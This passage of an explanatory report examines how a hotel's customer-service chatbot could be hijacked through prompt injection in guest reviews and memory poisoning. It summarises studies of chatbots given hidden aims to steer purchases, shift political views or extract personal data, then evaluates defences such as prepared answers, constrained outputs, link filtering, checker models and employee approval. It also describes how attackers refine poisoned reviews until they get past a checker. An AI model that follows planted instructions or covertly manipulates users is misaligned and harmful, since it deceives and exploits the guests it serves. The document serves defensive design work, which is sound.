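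This makes steered advice the hardest of these harms to catch. A guest usually discovers a false promise or a false confirmation, but nothing later contradicts the remark about street noise, and a guest who dislikes the resort will blame the resort rather than the advice. Even a manager who reads the transcript may see nothing odd, since an honest assistant could have written the same reply to a guest who slept badly.

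### Experiments on political opinion

Most of the evidence on how well chatbots persuade comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in Britain rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a language model and rated them again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told the model which position to argue for. On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

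GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original change in their views.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that general instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

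The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

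However, the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An attacker may therefore lose little persuasive power by having a model stick to true statements.

Lin and colleagues studied voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the change remained a month later. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than expected from campaign advertisements. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports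 that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points.

A smaller experiment tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when given personal details about its opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the participant's opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between people where the opponent had no such details. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time.

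The article originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 beat people when it had the details, but it does not establish that the details were the reason.

Newer models are more persuasive than even experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers made a model write about 51 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before sending it, the model lost this advantage but still matched debaters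 who had since had extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

### When the chatbot hides its aim

A chatbot that argues for a candidate makes its position obvious, and according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the American voter study knew it would try to persuade them. A hotel guest, by contrast, expects neutral help, and the experiment closest to that situation involves a bookshop.

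Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers believed they would receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score in the last column of the table combines noticing a bias with correctly naming the promoted books, and is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

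| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

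Replacing the search page with a chatbot did little by itself to change the share of people who chose a promoted book. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, that share more than doubled, and the labels did not reduce it significantly. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people the chatbot had steered were no more likely to take it than the others. Only about 5 in 100 gave up the book after learning about the trick.

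The models rarely made things up. They described the books they weren't promoting flatly and with caveats, and these two habits predicted people's choices better than praise for the promoted books did. The researchers did not assign the habits at random, so these habits may not have caused the choices. Still, the pattern closely resembles the reply about street noise.

In the bookshop, the promoted books were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards harmful options. Its 233 participants worked through imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product that probably didn't exist. One version of GPT-4o tried to help.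 Another earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and none if they chose the good one.

When the chatbot had a hidden aim, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of the financial cases, compared with 28.3 percent with the helpful version. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent.) For the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. Giving a third version a list of psychological tactics as well as the hidden aim made no significant difference. Most participants found the steering chatbots helpful. The study was small, and participants had nothing real at stake. The chatbot also knew each participant's personality scores, which a stranger's review could not supply.

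Developers have begun to run such tests themselves. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was told to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

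On policy and investments, both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did. On health, the version told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and did worse on one measure. Results also differed between India and the other two countries, so a test in one country may not predict the effect in another.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. A filter that searched for such tactics would flag the second version much less often, although the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people on policy.

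### Getting people to reveal information

A chatbot can also steer what people tell it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of instructions. One set left the chatbot as it was, one made it ask for personal details outright, and one made it give useful answers before asking. The fourth made it respond with sympathy, tell short stories about other people and promise confidentiality. The participants did not know the study's purpose (Euronews, 2025).

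*AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (King's College London, 2025) reports that malicious chatbots collected significantly more personal information than ordinary ones, up to 12.5 times as much. Chatbots that used sympathy worked best, and participants saw them as little riskier than ordinary chatbots.

Gating makes it harder for an attacker to obtain information that a manipulated assistant draws out of a user. A manipulated hotel assistant might get a guest to mention that their house will be empty for a fortnight, but it has no tool for sending this to a burglar. The attacker would need to access the hotel's chat records or persuade the guest to enter the information on a fraudulent page.

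### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

The researchers in these experiments wrote the chatbot's instructions themselves, but outsiders have started trying to influence assistants they do not control. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies doing this with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

1. A reader clicks the button on a company's web page.
2. The link opens the reader's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
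3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and adds an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks for advice.

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets an assistant to store instructions or false facts that affect later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Anyone can copy the method with free software whose makers promote it as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website.

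Microsoft observed attempts but did not measure how many worked. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also did not show that anyone bought something because of a planted recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also lists text hidden in web pages, documents and emails as a way to poison an assistant's memory, but the campaigns it found used links.

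A gate could stop part of this attack, because saving a memory is an action and the software could ask the user first. But the instruction arrives in the box where users type, so a gate that accepts the user's messages as approval might let it through. Once the assistant has saved the instruction, the biased recommendation is ordinary speech, which a gate on actions doesn't check.

### The hotel assistant recommends a rival

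A similar attack on the hotel assistant doesn't require the assistant to have a memory, because the poisoned review stays in the hotel's database. Telling the assistant to put the rival's resort at the top of a list might achieve little, judging by the small effect of listing promoted books first. Telling it to describe the hotel without enthusiasm and mention its drawbacks would work better for the rival.

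The hotel might notice if its assistant started naming the resort in one reply out of ten. It would have more trouble noticing steering that never mentions a competitor. The assistant could describe the family rooms in one dull sentence, add that some guests found them small, and leave the parent to look elsewhere. The hotel would see fewer bookings, which could have many causes.

A guest who complained would also have a weaker legal case than one who received a false refund promise. The Air Canada ruling covered misleading statements as well as false ones. But the guest would have to show that a set of true sentences was misleading and that the choice of hotel caused a loss.

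### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Participants in these experiments had reasons to keep reading that hotel guests don't. The researchers paid them and usually required a minimum number of exchanges: two in the largest political study, five in the Gemini study and ten in the study with harmful options. A guest can close the window after one sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI.

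The political effects are also modest, and more than half of the change disappears within a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that conversations of about six minutes seldom changed how people planned to vote. But a guest may book within minutes of getting advice, so the effect doesn't have to last. Most people also care much less about which of two unfamiliar hotels they choose than about who becomes president. Weak preferences may partly explain why the bookshop effect was so large. However, the books cost no more than $10 and the participants weren't spending their own money, whereas someone about to pay $600 would probably compare several websites.

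*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that most kinds of AI message shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither dialogue nor tailoring did demonstrably better than one generic message. The result for dialogue contradicts the largest political study. It is also only partly reassuring, because an attacker who needs only one good message does not need to control a conversation.

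Controlling a conversation through a review would be difficult because the attacker writes the text once, without knowing what the guest will ask. The text also has to compete with the hotel's own instructions in the prompt, and the guest can change the subject at any time. The attacker does not have to script the replies, though. Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden aim worked about as well without a list of tactics. A short instruction can state an aim, but getting the model to adopt it is harder.

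### A model built to be honest

In the experiments with hidden aims, whoever set up the chatbot wanted it to steer people. The hotel, by contrast, wants honest answers, so a planted instruction has to overcome both the hotel's instructions and the model's training. None of these experiments measured whether text hidden by a stranger changes what a customer buys.

As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 guests ask for advice and covert persuasion raises the share who choose the rival by 13.8 percentage points. That was the difference in the bookshop study between the chatbot that hid its persuasion and the one that only listed promoted books first. A company that instructed its own chatbot to steer people would change the choices of about 1,380 guests. An attacker whose hidden text worked in 17.5 percent of conversations, the rate Chang and colleagues found for altered content on a recent model,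 would change about 240. At a success rate of 2 percent, the attacker would change about 28.

Even these lower figures may be too high, because they depend on the assumptions that a model persuades as well on an outsider's instructions as on its operator's, and that people choose hotels as readily as free books. The evidence therefore gives much more reason to worry about operators who tell their chatbots to persuade than about outsiders who plant an instruction, at least for models that usually resist injection.

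Honesty training may offer less protection once an instruction has got through. Gemini swayed people on policy and investments even when told not to deceive them, and the bookshop chatbots rarely needed to make anything up. Some models refuse plainly harmful requests. The models Zhan and colleagues used would not ask users for personal information until the researchers gave them a role such as detective. A request to mention street noise to families looks much more innocent, and a model could carry it out without saying anything false.

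## Limiting what the model can say

A hotel can restrict what its assistant says much as it restricts what the assistant does. Under the strictest measures, the model can only choose among sentences that staff wrote in advance, while under the loosest it writes freely and other software, a second model or an employee checks the result. Stricter measures protect better but make the assistant less useful, so a hotel will probably want different measures for different questions.

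### Prepared answers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates each request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees what the action returns. The hotel could apply this to answers by having its staff write 16 texts for the model to choose from. When a guest asks "When can I get into my room?", the model outputs the number 7, and the software displays text 7, which gives the check-in time. The model has not read any reviews, so a hidden instruction in one cannot affect its choice.

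How much this narrows the attacker's options can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among 16 texts carries 4 bits, because four such answers can pick out one text (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). A free reply might have 200 tokens, the word fragments from which models build text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6, so the reply carries up to about 3,300 bits, which allows 10^1000 different replies. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones include every telephone number an attacker might own and every possible accusation against the guesthouse owner.

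A model limited to prepared texts can't relay phishing or defame anyone, unless staff write such content into the list. It can persuade only by choosing which text to show. It can still make false promises and fabricate confirmations. Suppose text 11 reads "Your refund is approved" and text 12 reads "Your refund is not approved." The model must choose without seeing the booking record, because the pattern keeps lookup results from it. The choice carries one bit, but a wrong one could cost the guest $600. The number of bits measures how many different things the model can say, and is a poor guide to how much harm one of them would do.

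The booking record should therefore decide between those two texts:

1. The guest asks, "Has my refund come through?"
2. The model identifies the question as one about refund status, and does nothing else.
3. The software finds the signed-in guest's booking and reads the refund entry.
4. The software displays the matching text: "Booking for 12 to 14 June: the hotel has not approved a refund."

If the model misreads the question, the guest gets an irrelevant answer and can usually tell. The text names the booking so that a guest with two reservations doesn't apply a true answer to the wrong one. The record can still be out of date, for example if an employee agreed to a refund by phone and forgot to enter it.

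Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also allow prepared actions with blanks for the model to fill in. A blank that accepts any text is dangerous in a reply, because a manipulated model could put an attacker's number in "Please ring ___ about your payment." In another of their designs, the model writes only a variable's name where a value belongs, and conventional software inserts the value. The hotel could do this with prices, times and telephone numbers. The model could still write a false sentence around a correct value, such as "You will not have to pay the $600."

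These restrictions make the model much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the pattern for an assistant that searches a user's files, and conclude that it shifts most of the work to whoever designs the commands and mostly removes the model's ability to handle loosely worded searches. A hotel guest would run into the same limit by asking something the staff hadn't anticipated, such as whether a cello fits in the luggage room.

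### Restricting the form of an answer

Staff cannot write the answer to "Do families like this hotel?" in advance, because it changes with each review. Costa and colleagues avoid both prewritten answers and unrestricted text by limiting the form of the answer. They rank outputs by how much information each can carry. A yes or no carries the least, a choice from a list carries more, and free text has no limit. In their system, FIDES, a separate model without tools reads the untrusted material. The software lets that model produce only tokens that fit the required form, so a yes-or-no field can contain only yes or no.

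The label on the result then records its form as well as its source. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no even for a consequential action, because hostile text can influence only one bit, while refusing free text from the same source. Costa and colleagues argue that such small outputs are less useful for delivering hidden instructions or smuggling out data. They are right, but one bit is enough for a false answer. If a single model reads all the reviews and reports whether families liked the hotel, one poisoned review could change its answer from yes to no.

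The hotel can limit that by having a fresh copy of the model read each review alone and classify it as positive, mixed or negative. Ordinary software then counts the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this map-reduce, and in their version a malicious document can affect only its own classification. If 36 of 40 families liked the hotel and a rival adds one poisoned review, the assistant would report 36 out of 41, or 88 percent instead of 90. The rival would need ten fake reviews to bring the figure down to 72 percent, and those reviews would work just as well without hidden instructions.

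An answer in this form cannot contain a promise, a confirmation, a phone number or an accusation. A manipulated model can still steer the guest, but only through the count it gives. The guest also doesn't see the reasons behind the opinions. A parent would learn that most families enjoyed their stay, but not that the pool has no shallow end, unless the hotel had made the pool a category.

### Composing the answer without the customer's words

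Customers can also attack a chatbot. To defend against this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose context minimisation, which removes material from the prompt once the system no longer needs it. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query's result.

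This would probably have prevented the one-dollar Tahoe. The model writing the reply would have seen the dealership's price, but not Bakke's instruction to agree with everything. It also would not have seen Fraser's claim to be a manager. The query has to be narrow, though, because if it includes a free-text field for special requests, a customer can put instructions there, and they will remain after the deletion.

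Deleting the user's message before the query results arrive mainly reduces false promises that a customer has tried to extract, and it also makes it harder to coax the assistant into an accusation. It does much less to protect an honest guest whose answer draws on a poisoned review, because the review arrives with the query results, after the deletion.

The model also loses information that the customer wanted it to keep. A guest who mentions using a wheelchair and then asks about rooms will get a list that ignores the wheelchair, unless the query has a field for accessibility. The model also cannot interpret a follow-up such as "And the cheaper one?" once it has lost the previous question.

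### A furniture shop's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these ideas to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions about opening hours, promotions and assembly, and can also file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. They assume the chatbot looks up general information only in the company's own documents, not in product reviews. An injection in those documents is unlikely, and the company could presumably trace it to an employee.

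The main danger is then the customer's own message. A fraudster might trick a customer into pasting in a malicious prompt, which makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it into a link. Other customers might get the chatbot to say something ridiculous and post a screenshot. The researchers consider three designs:

- A topic filter. A classifier decides whether each message concerns furniture, and the chatbot refuses the rest. This causes some wrongful refusals. A customer can also get around it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated one, because the filter makes a single decision about the whole message.
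- A list of allowed requests. The software converts the message into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the requests on the list. If one is similar enough, the software carries out the request and sends the result to the customer. It wrongly blocks honest requests that nobody foresaw. An attacker may be able to word a message so that it matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to carry out.
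- Context minimisation. If a model has to summarise or format the result, it sees only the cleaned-up request and the result.

A request can be safe to carry out and still produce a wrong answer. A customer who asks "Can I return a sofa I have already assembled?" might be shown the answer to "Can I return a sofa?", which is yes. The shop's text would be accurate, but the customer could reasonably think it applied to assembled sofas. The shop could reduce this risk by displaying the matched question above the answer.

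The hotel assistant does not meet the researchers' main assumption, because it reads reviews that anyone can write. The hotel could meet it by cutting off the assistant's access to reviews and letting guests read them on a separate page. This would remove one popular feature, along with the easiest way for an outsider to give the assistant instructions.

### Different rules for different parts of a reply

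Labels on data can also restrict replies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, by Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes a system that compares the label on information with the label on its destination before every transfer. Outputs count as destinations, so the system can keep confidential text out of a reply. FIDES does not check replies by default, but an operator can change that.

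A single rule for the whole reply would have to either block every summary of the reviews or allow the poisoned ones. Costa and colleagues' system can label separate fields of structured data, which suggests that the hotel could instead divide each reply into two boxes. One, headed "From the hotel", would accept only text based entirely on the hotel's own records. The other, headed "From other guests", would also accept text based on reviews. A planted sentence about refunds could then appear only in the second box, where a guest has less reason to take it as the hotel's word.

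This division should make false promises, fabricated confirmations and fake payment warnings less convincing. It does little about defamation, because the guest still reads the accusation, or about persuasion, because guests read reviews in order to be influenced by them. It also makes some good answers impossible. "Guests complained last winter that the pool was cold, and we have since installed a heater" combines both sources, so the whole sentence would have to go in the box for guests' opinions.

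Bhattarai and Vu accept that such software can guarantee protection only against forbidden actions and data transfers, not against unsafe suggestions in the model's text.

### Confirmations from the booking system

The best measure against fabricated confirmations is to let the software that did the work report it. When a guest cancels, the booking system changes the record, reads it back and issues a notice with the date, the amount and a reference number. The system shows the notice outside the chat window and emails it to the address on the booking, two places where the model cannot write.

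The model can still write "Your booking is cancelled" in the chat when nobody has cancelled it, and the guest may not notice that no official cancellation notice has arrived. The booking system could help by displaying the booking's current status beside every chat about it, such as "Your room for Friday is still booked. Free cancellation ends tomorrow at 6 p.m." A guest who has just read the opposite in the chat could then compare the two statements on the screen.

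The software could also search each reply for phrases such as "I have cancelled" and hold the reply back if the log contains no cancellation. Advani's phrase search was fairly accurate, but the agents it was tested on were not trying to avoid it. A manipulated model could write "All sorted, enjoy your evening" and still leave the guest believing that it had cancelled.

These measures barely make the model less useful, because guests want a reference number anyway. They do little to prevent the other four harms, except for false claims that the hotel has already issued a refund. Fraudsters could also imitate the notice in a separate email, as they already do with notices from banks.

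### Links and telephone numbers

A phishing relay has to direct the guest to the attacker, usually through a link or a telephone number. Software can look for these without judging whether the text around them is true. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) explains how Gemini does this for links. Gemini checks links against Google's list of dangerous websites and replaces bad ones with "suspicious link removed". It also does not display images from outside addresses, which prevents automatic leaks.

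Other layers scan incoming emails and files for malicious instructions, remind the model to ignore them, ask users to confirm risky actions such as deleting calendar events, and tell users when Gemini has blocked something. The post does not mention phone numbers, but the Gmail attack that Figueroa published four weeks later relied on one.

Google can now change these rules faster. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a central policy engine that controls link removal, user confirmation and the combinations of tools that Gemini may use. Engineers can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, for example to remove any text that matches a certain pattern, while they retrain the slower, learned defences. Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched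 on and then off. Gavish writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on," and gives no success rates.

The hotel has an easier task than Google, which has to tell bad links from all the links that people might legitimately send each other. The hotel knows its own website and its two or three telephone numbers, so it can remove all other links and numbers. The rule should compare each link's complete address, because HashJack hid instructions after the "#" in the address of a genuine website.

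Some relays would still get through:

- The model can spell a number out in words or spread it over two replies.
- It can tell the guest to search for a "payments desk" whose page the attacker controls.
- It can ask for the card number in the chat, which helps an attacker who can read the hotel's chat records.

The rule also blocks useful answers. A guest who needs a taxi or a late-night pharmacy can get a number only if staff have added it to the list. Filters on incoming material can block useful answers too. According to Google's help page on malicious content, Gemini may leave out the suspicious part or may not answer at all, for example when a user asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious. If the hotel assistant behaved like this, a rival could post one obviously poisoned review to stop it from discussing any of the reviews.

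### Showing where a statement came from

Showing a source beside each statement helps the guest judge it. "Free cancellation until 6 p.m. (hotel policy, updated 3 May)" deserves more trust than the same words followed by "(guest review)". Software outside the model has to attach the source, because a manipulated model could attribute a stranger's words to the hotel.

Costa and colleagues describe a kind of label that could supply this information. It lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and when data is combined, the lists are merged. The list can therefore grow quickly. Once the assistant has read the policy page and 300 reviews, the accurate label for all its answers is "hotel staff and 300 strangers", which gives a guest no useful information.

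Researchers are looking for ways to make labels narrower. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which parts of the prompt influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from only those parts. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can carry a shorter list of sources.

A simpler option is to have the model select a review and the software copy a passage from it word for word, with a link to the original. This prevents the model from inventing accusations like the one in the Munich case. It does not stop the model from passing on a lie planted in a review, or from selecting only the reviews by the four unhappy families. The bookshop experiment suggests that labels would do little to help a hotel counter persuasion.

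### A second model that checks the reply

An operator can also let the assistant write freely and have a second model check each reply before the guest sees it. The checker receives the draft and the hotel's records, and looks for promises the policy does not support, claimed actions that are missing from the log, unfamiliar contact details, and accusations against named people. This is the only measure here that could reduce all five harms while leaving the assistant free to answer unexpected questions. It would be weakest against persuasion, because a biased reply can consist entirely of true statements that the records do not contradict.

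Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such checkers to make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive two models, but not to guarantee protection. One reason, given by Bhattarai and Vu, is that if a model decides what counts as an instruction from the text alone, an attacker can write text that imitates an instruction. This applies to a checking model as much as to the first one. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training cannot rule out such an attack, not that every system will fall to one.

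The checker is harder to attack if it reads only the draft and the hotel's records, not the reviews. It then cannot encounter the hidden instruction directly, so the attacker would have to get the first model to write something that also deceives the checker, such as "Note for quality control: the manager approved this refund." But a checker that has not read the reviews cannot tell whether a summary of them is fair.

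The checker also needs facts to compare with the draft. The models Advani tested as checkers saw only the transcript and might have done better with access to the booking record. But ordinary software can check a simple claim, such as whether a booking still exists, against the record without a model.

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies, of which 20 contain a planted falsehood, and the checker catches 90 percent of those but also blocks 2 percent of honest replies. It would block 18 falsehoods and about 200 honest replies, and two falsehoods would reach guests. More than nine in ten blocked replies would be honest, which would tempt a busy manager to loosen the settings.

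Such rates also depend on the attacker. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, because finding weaknesses by hand is slow. Adapting the attack after each failure raised the attacker's success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases, SecurityWeek reported. The figure is for defences against injection in general, and the research paper behind it, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), tested scenarios in which an attacker tries to extract data. It therefore does not show how often a false promise would get past a checker. Still, it suggests that a test with a fixed set of attacks will often make a defence look stronger than it is, as Guo and colleagues' trained attacker also showed.

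Attackers can easily practise on a public chatbot. The rival posts a review, asks the assistant about breakfast, checks whether the false sentence appears, and edits the review. If each new version had a 2 percent chance of getting past the checker, independently of the others, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of 50 versions got through. A hotel can slow this down by delaying new reviews before the assistant reads them and by having someone investigate repeated blocks.

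### Approval by an employee

Some statements could cost a business enough money that a person should approve them first. The hotel could require an employee to approve any refund, discount or compensation above $50 before the guest sees the offer. At BMW Toronto, the human check came only after the customer had seen the offer.

Such a limit works only if software can recognise a commitment. "We will refund $480" contains an amount, but "Don't worry, we will make this right" does not, and a guest could reasonably rely on either. The hotel can partly solve this by turning offers into tool calls. To offer a refund, the model must request it from the booking system, stating the booking and the amount. An ordinary gate can then apply the limit, and the system issues the approved offer with a reference number. The hotel would tell guests on the booking page that only offers with such a number are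 valid. If the model still promised money in the chat, the promise would contradict a notice the guest had already seen.

Employee approval reduces false promises but has little effect on the other harms. The workload depends on when approval is required. If the assistant has 400 conversations a day, 5 percent of them involve more than $50, and each approval takes three minutes, an employee would spend an hour a day approving requests above $50. If the hotel required approval whenever money came up, and that was in 30 percent of conversations, it would take six hours. A tired employee is also more likely to approve a bad request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking a message could be much harder by voice than on a screen.

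A limit on each offer does not limit the total. An attacker who triggers $50 refunds for 200 guests costs the hotel $10,000 without any refund going to an employee for review, so the hotel also needs a daily maximum. When a refund does go to an employee, the employee should decide from the booking record, not from the model's explanation, which may be part of the attack.

### Reaching a person in California

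From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1609 will require large businesses to let customers reach a person. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and customers whose account address is in California. It would apply to a large hotel chain but not to an independent hotel.

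During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a human agent on every platform where the business provides customer service. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each wait on hold below 15 minutes and the total below an hour. It may not present its chatbot as a human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under this law.

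The first detailed version was stricter. It required human service within five minutes and a process for complaints from people who could not reach anyone, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). In April 2026 a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), objected to the short hold-time limits and to the inclusion of free services. The final law allows longer waits and excludes services with a free option. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building the handover to a human into their products.

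A human agent can correct a false promise or a misstated policy before the guest acts on it. The law also helps against phishing relays by requiring online businesses with telephone support to display their number clearly on their website, where a suspicious guest can compare it with the one in the chat. But a guest who believes a false confirmation has no reason to ask for an agent.

A delay can also defeat the law's purpose. A guest might ask to speak to a person at 5:50 p.m. about a booking that becomes nonrefundable at 6 p.m. If the hotel offers an appointment the next morning, it may have complied with the law, but the guest still owes $600. The hotel could fix this by treating the time of the request as the time of cancellation.

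The law also lets a business take the request through typed commands or spoken words in the conversation. A manipulated model that handles such requests could ignore them, pretend to transfer the guest, or give the guest an attacker's phone number as the hotel's. A button outside the chat that connects the guest to reception without involving the model avoids this.

### The hotel assistant redesigned

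With these measures, the hotel could divide the assistant's work by how much a false answer would cost.

| What the guest asks about | Where the answer comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Their booking, payment or refund | Software, from the booking record | The record is out of date |
| Hotel rules and opening hours | Texts written by staff | The model picks the wrong text |
| Other guests' opinions | Software that counts classified reviews and quotes some of them | Fake reviews, or an unfair choice of quotations |
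| The local area | The model, from a guide written by staff, with unknown links and numbers removed | The model makes an ordinary error |
| A refund or discount outside the rules | An employee | The employee approves a bad request |

The model still interprets the guest's question, so guests don't have to work through a menu. It writes freely only about the local area, and the prompt for those answers contains no reviews. A hidden instruction in a review now reaches only the copy of the model that classifies that review. The software picks quotations at random from each category, so a planted instruction can't determine the selection. The software could still quote a review that contains a lie, so staff would have to read reviews before it may quote them.

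The assistant can no longer do several things that guests might have liked:

- Summarise the reviews in its own words or explain why people disliked the pool.
- Tell a guest how the cancellation policy applies to an unusual case, such as a flight grounded by a storm.
- Bargain over a price or offer something to an unhappy guest.
- Give the telephone number of a restaurant that is not in the hotel's guide.
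- Compare the hotel with the guesthouse next door or discuss its owner.
- Confirm a change in the chat without a notice from the booking system.

Employees would have to take over some of this work, so the hotel would lose part of the savings that made a chatbot attractive. If the hotel finds the chatbot too limited, it could relax the rule on reviews first, since a misleading remark about breakfast harms a guest much less than a false answer about a refund.

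The redesign gives guests little protection from the hotel itself. Staff write the texts, the local guide and the review categories, and could word all of them to steer families towards the expensive rooms.
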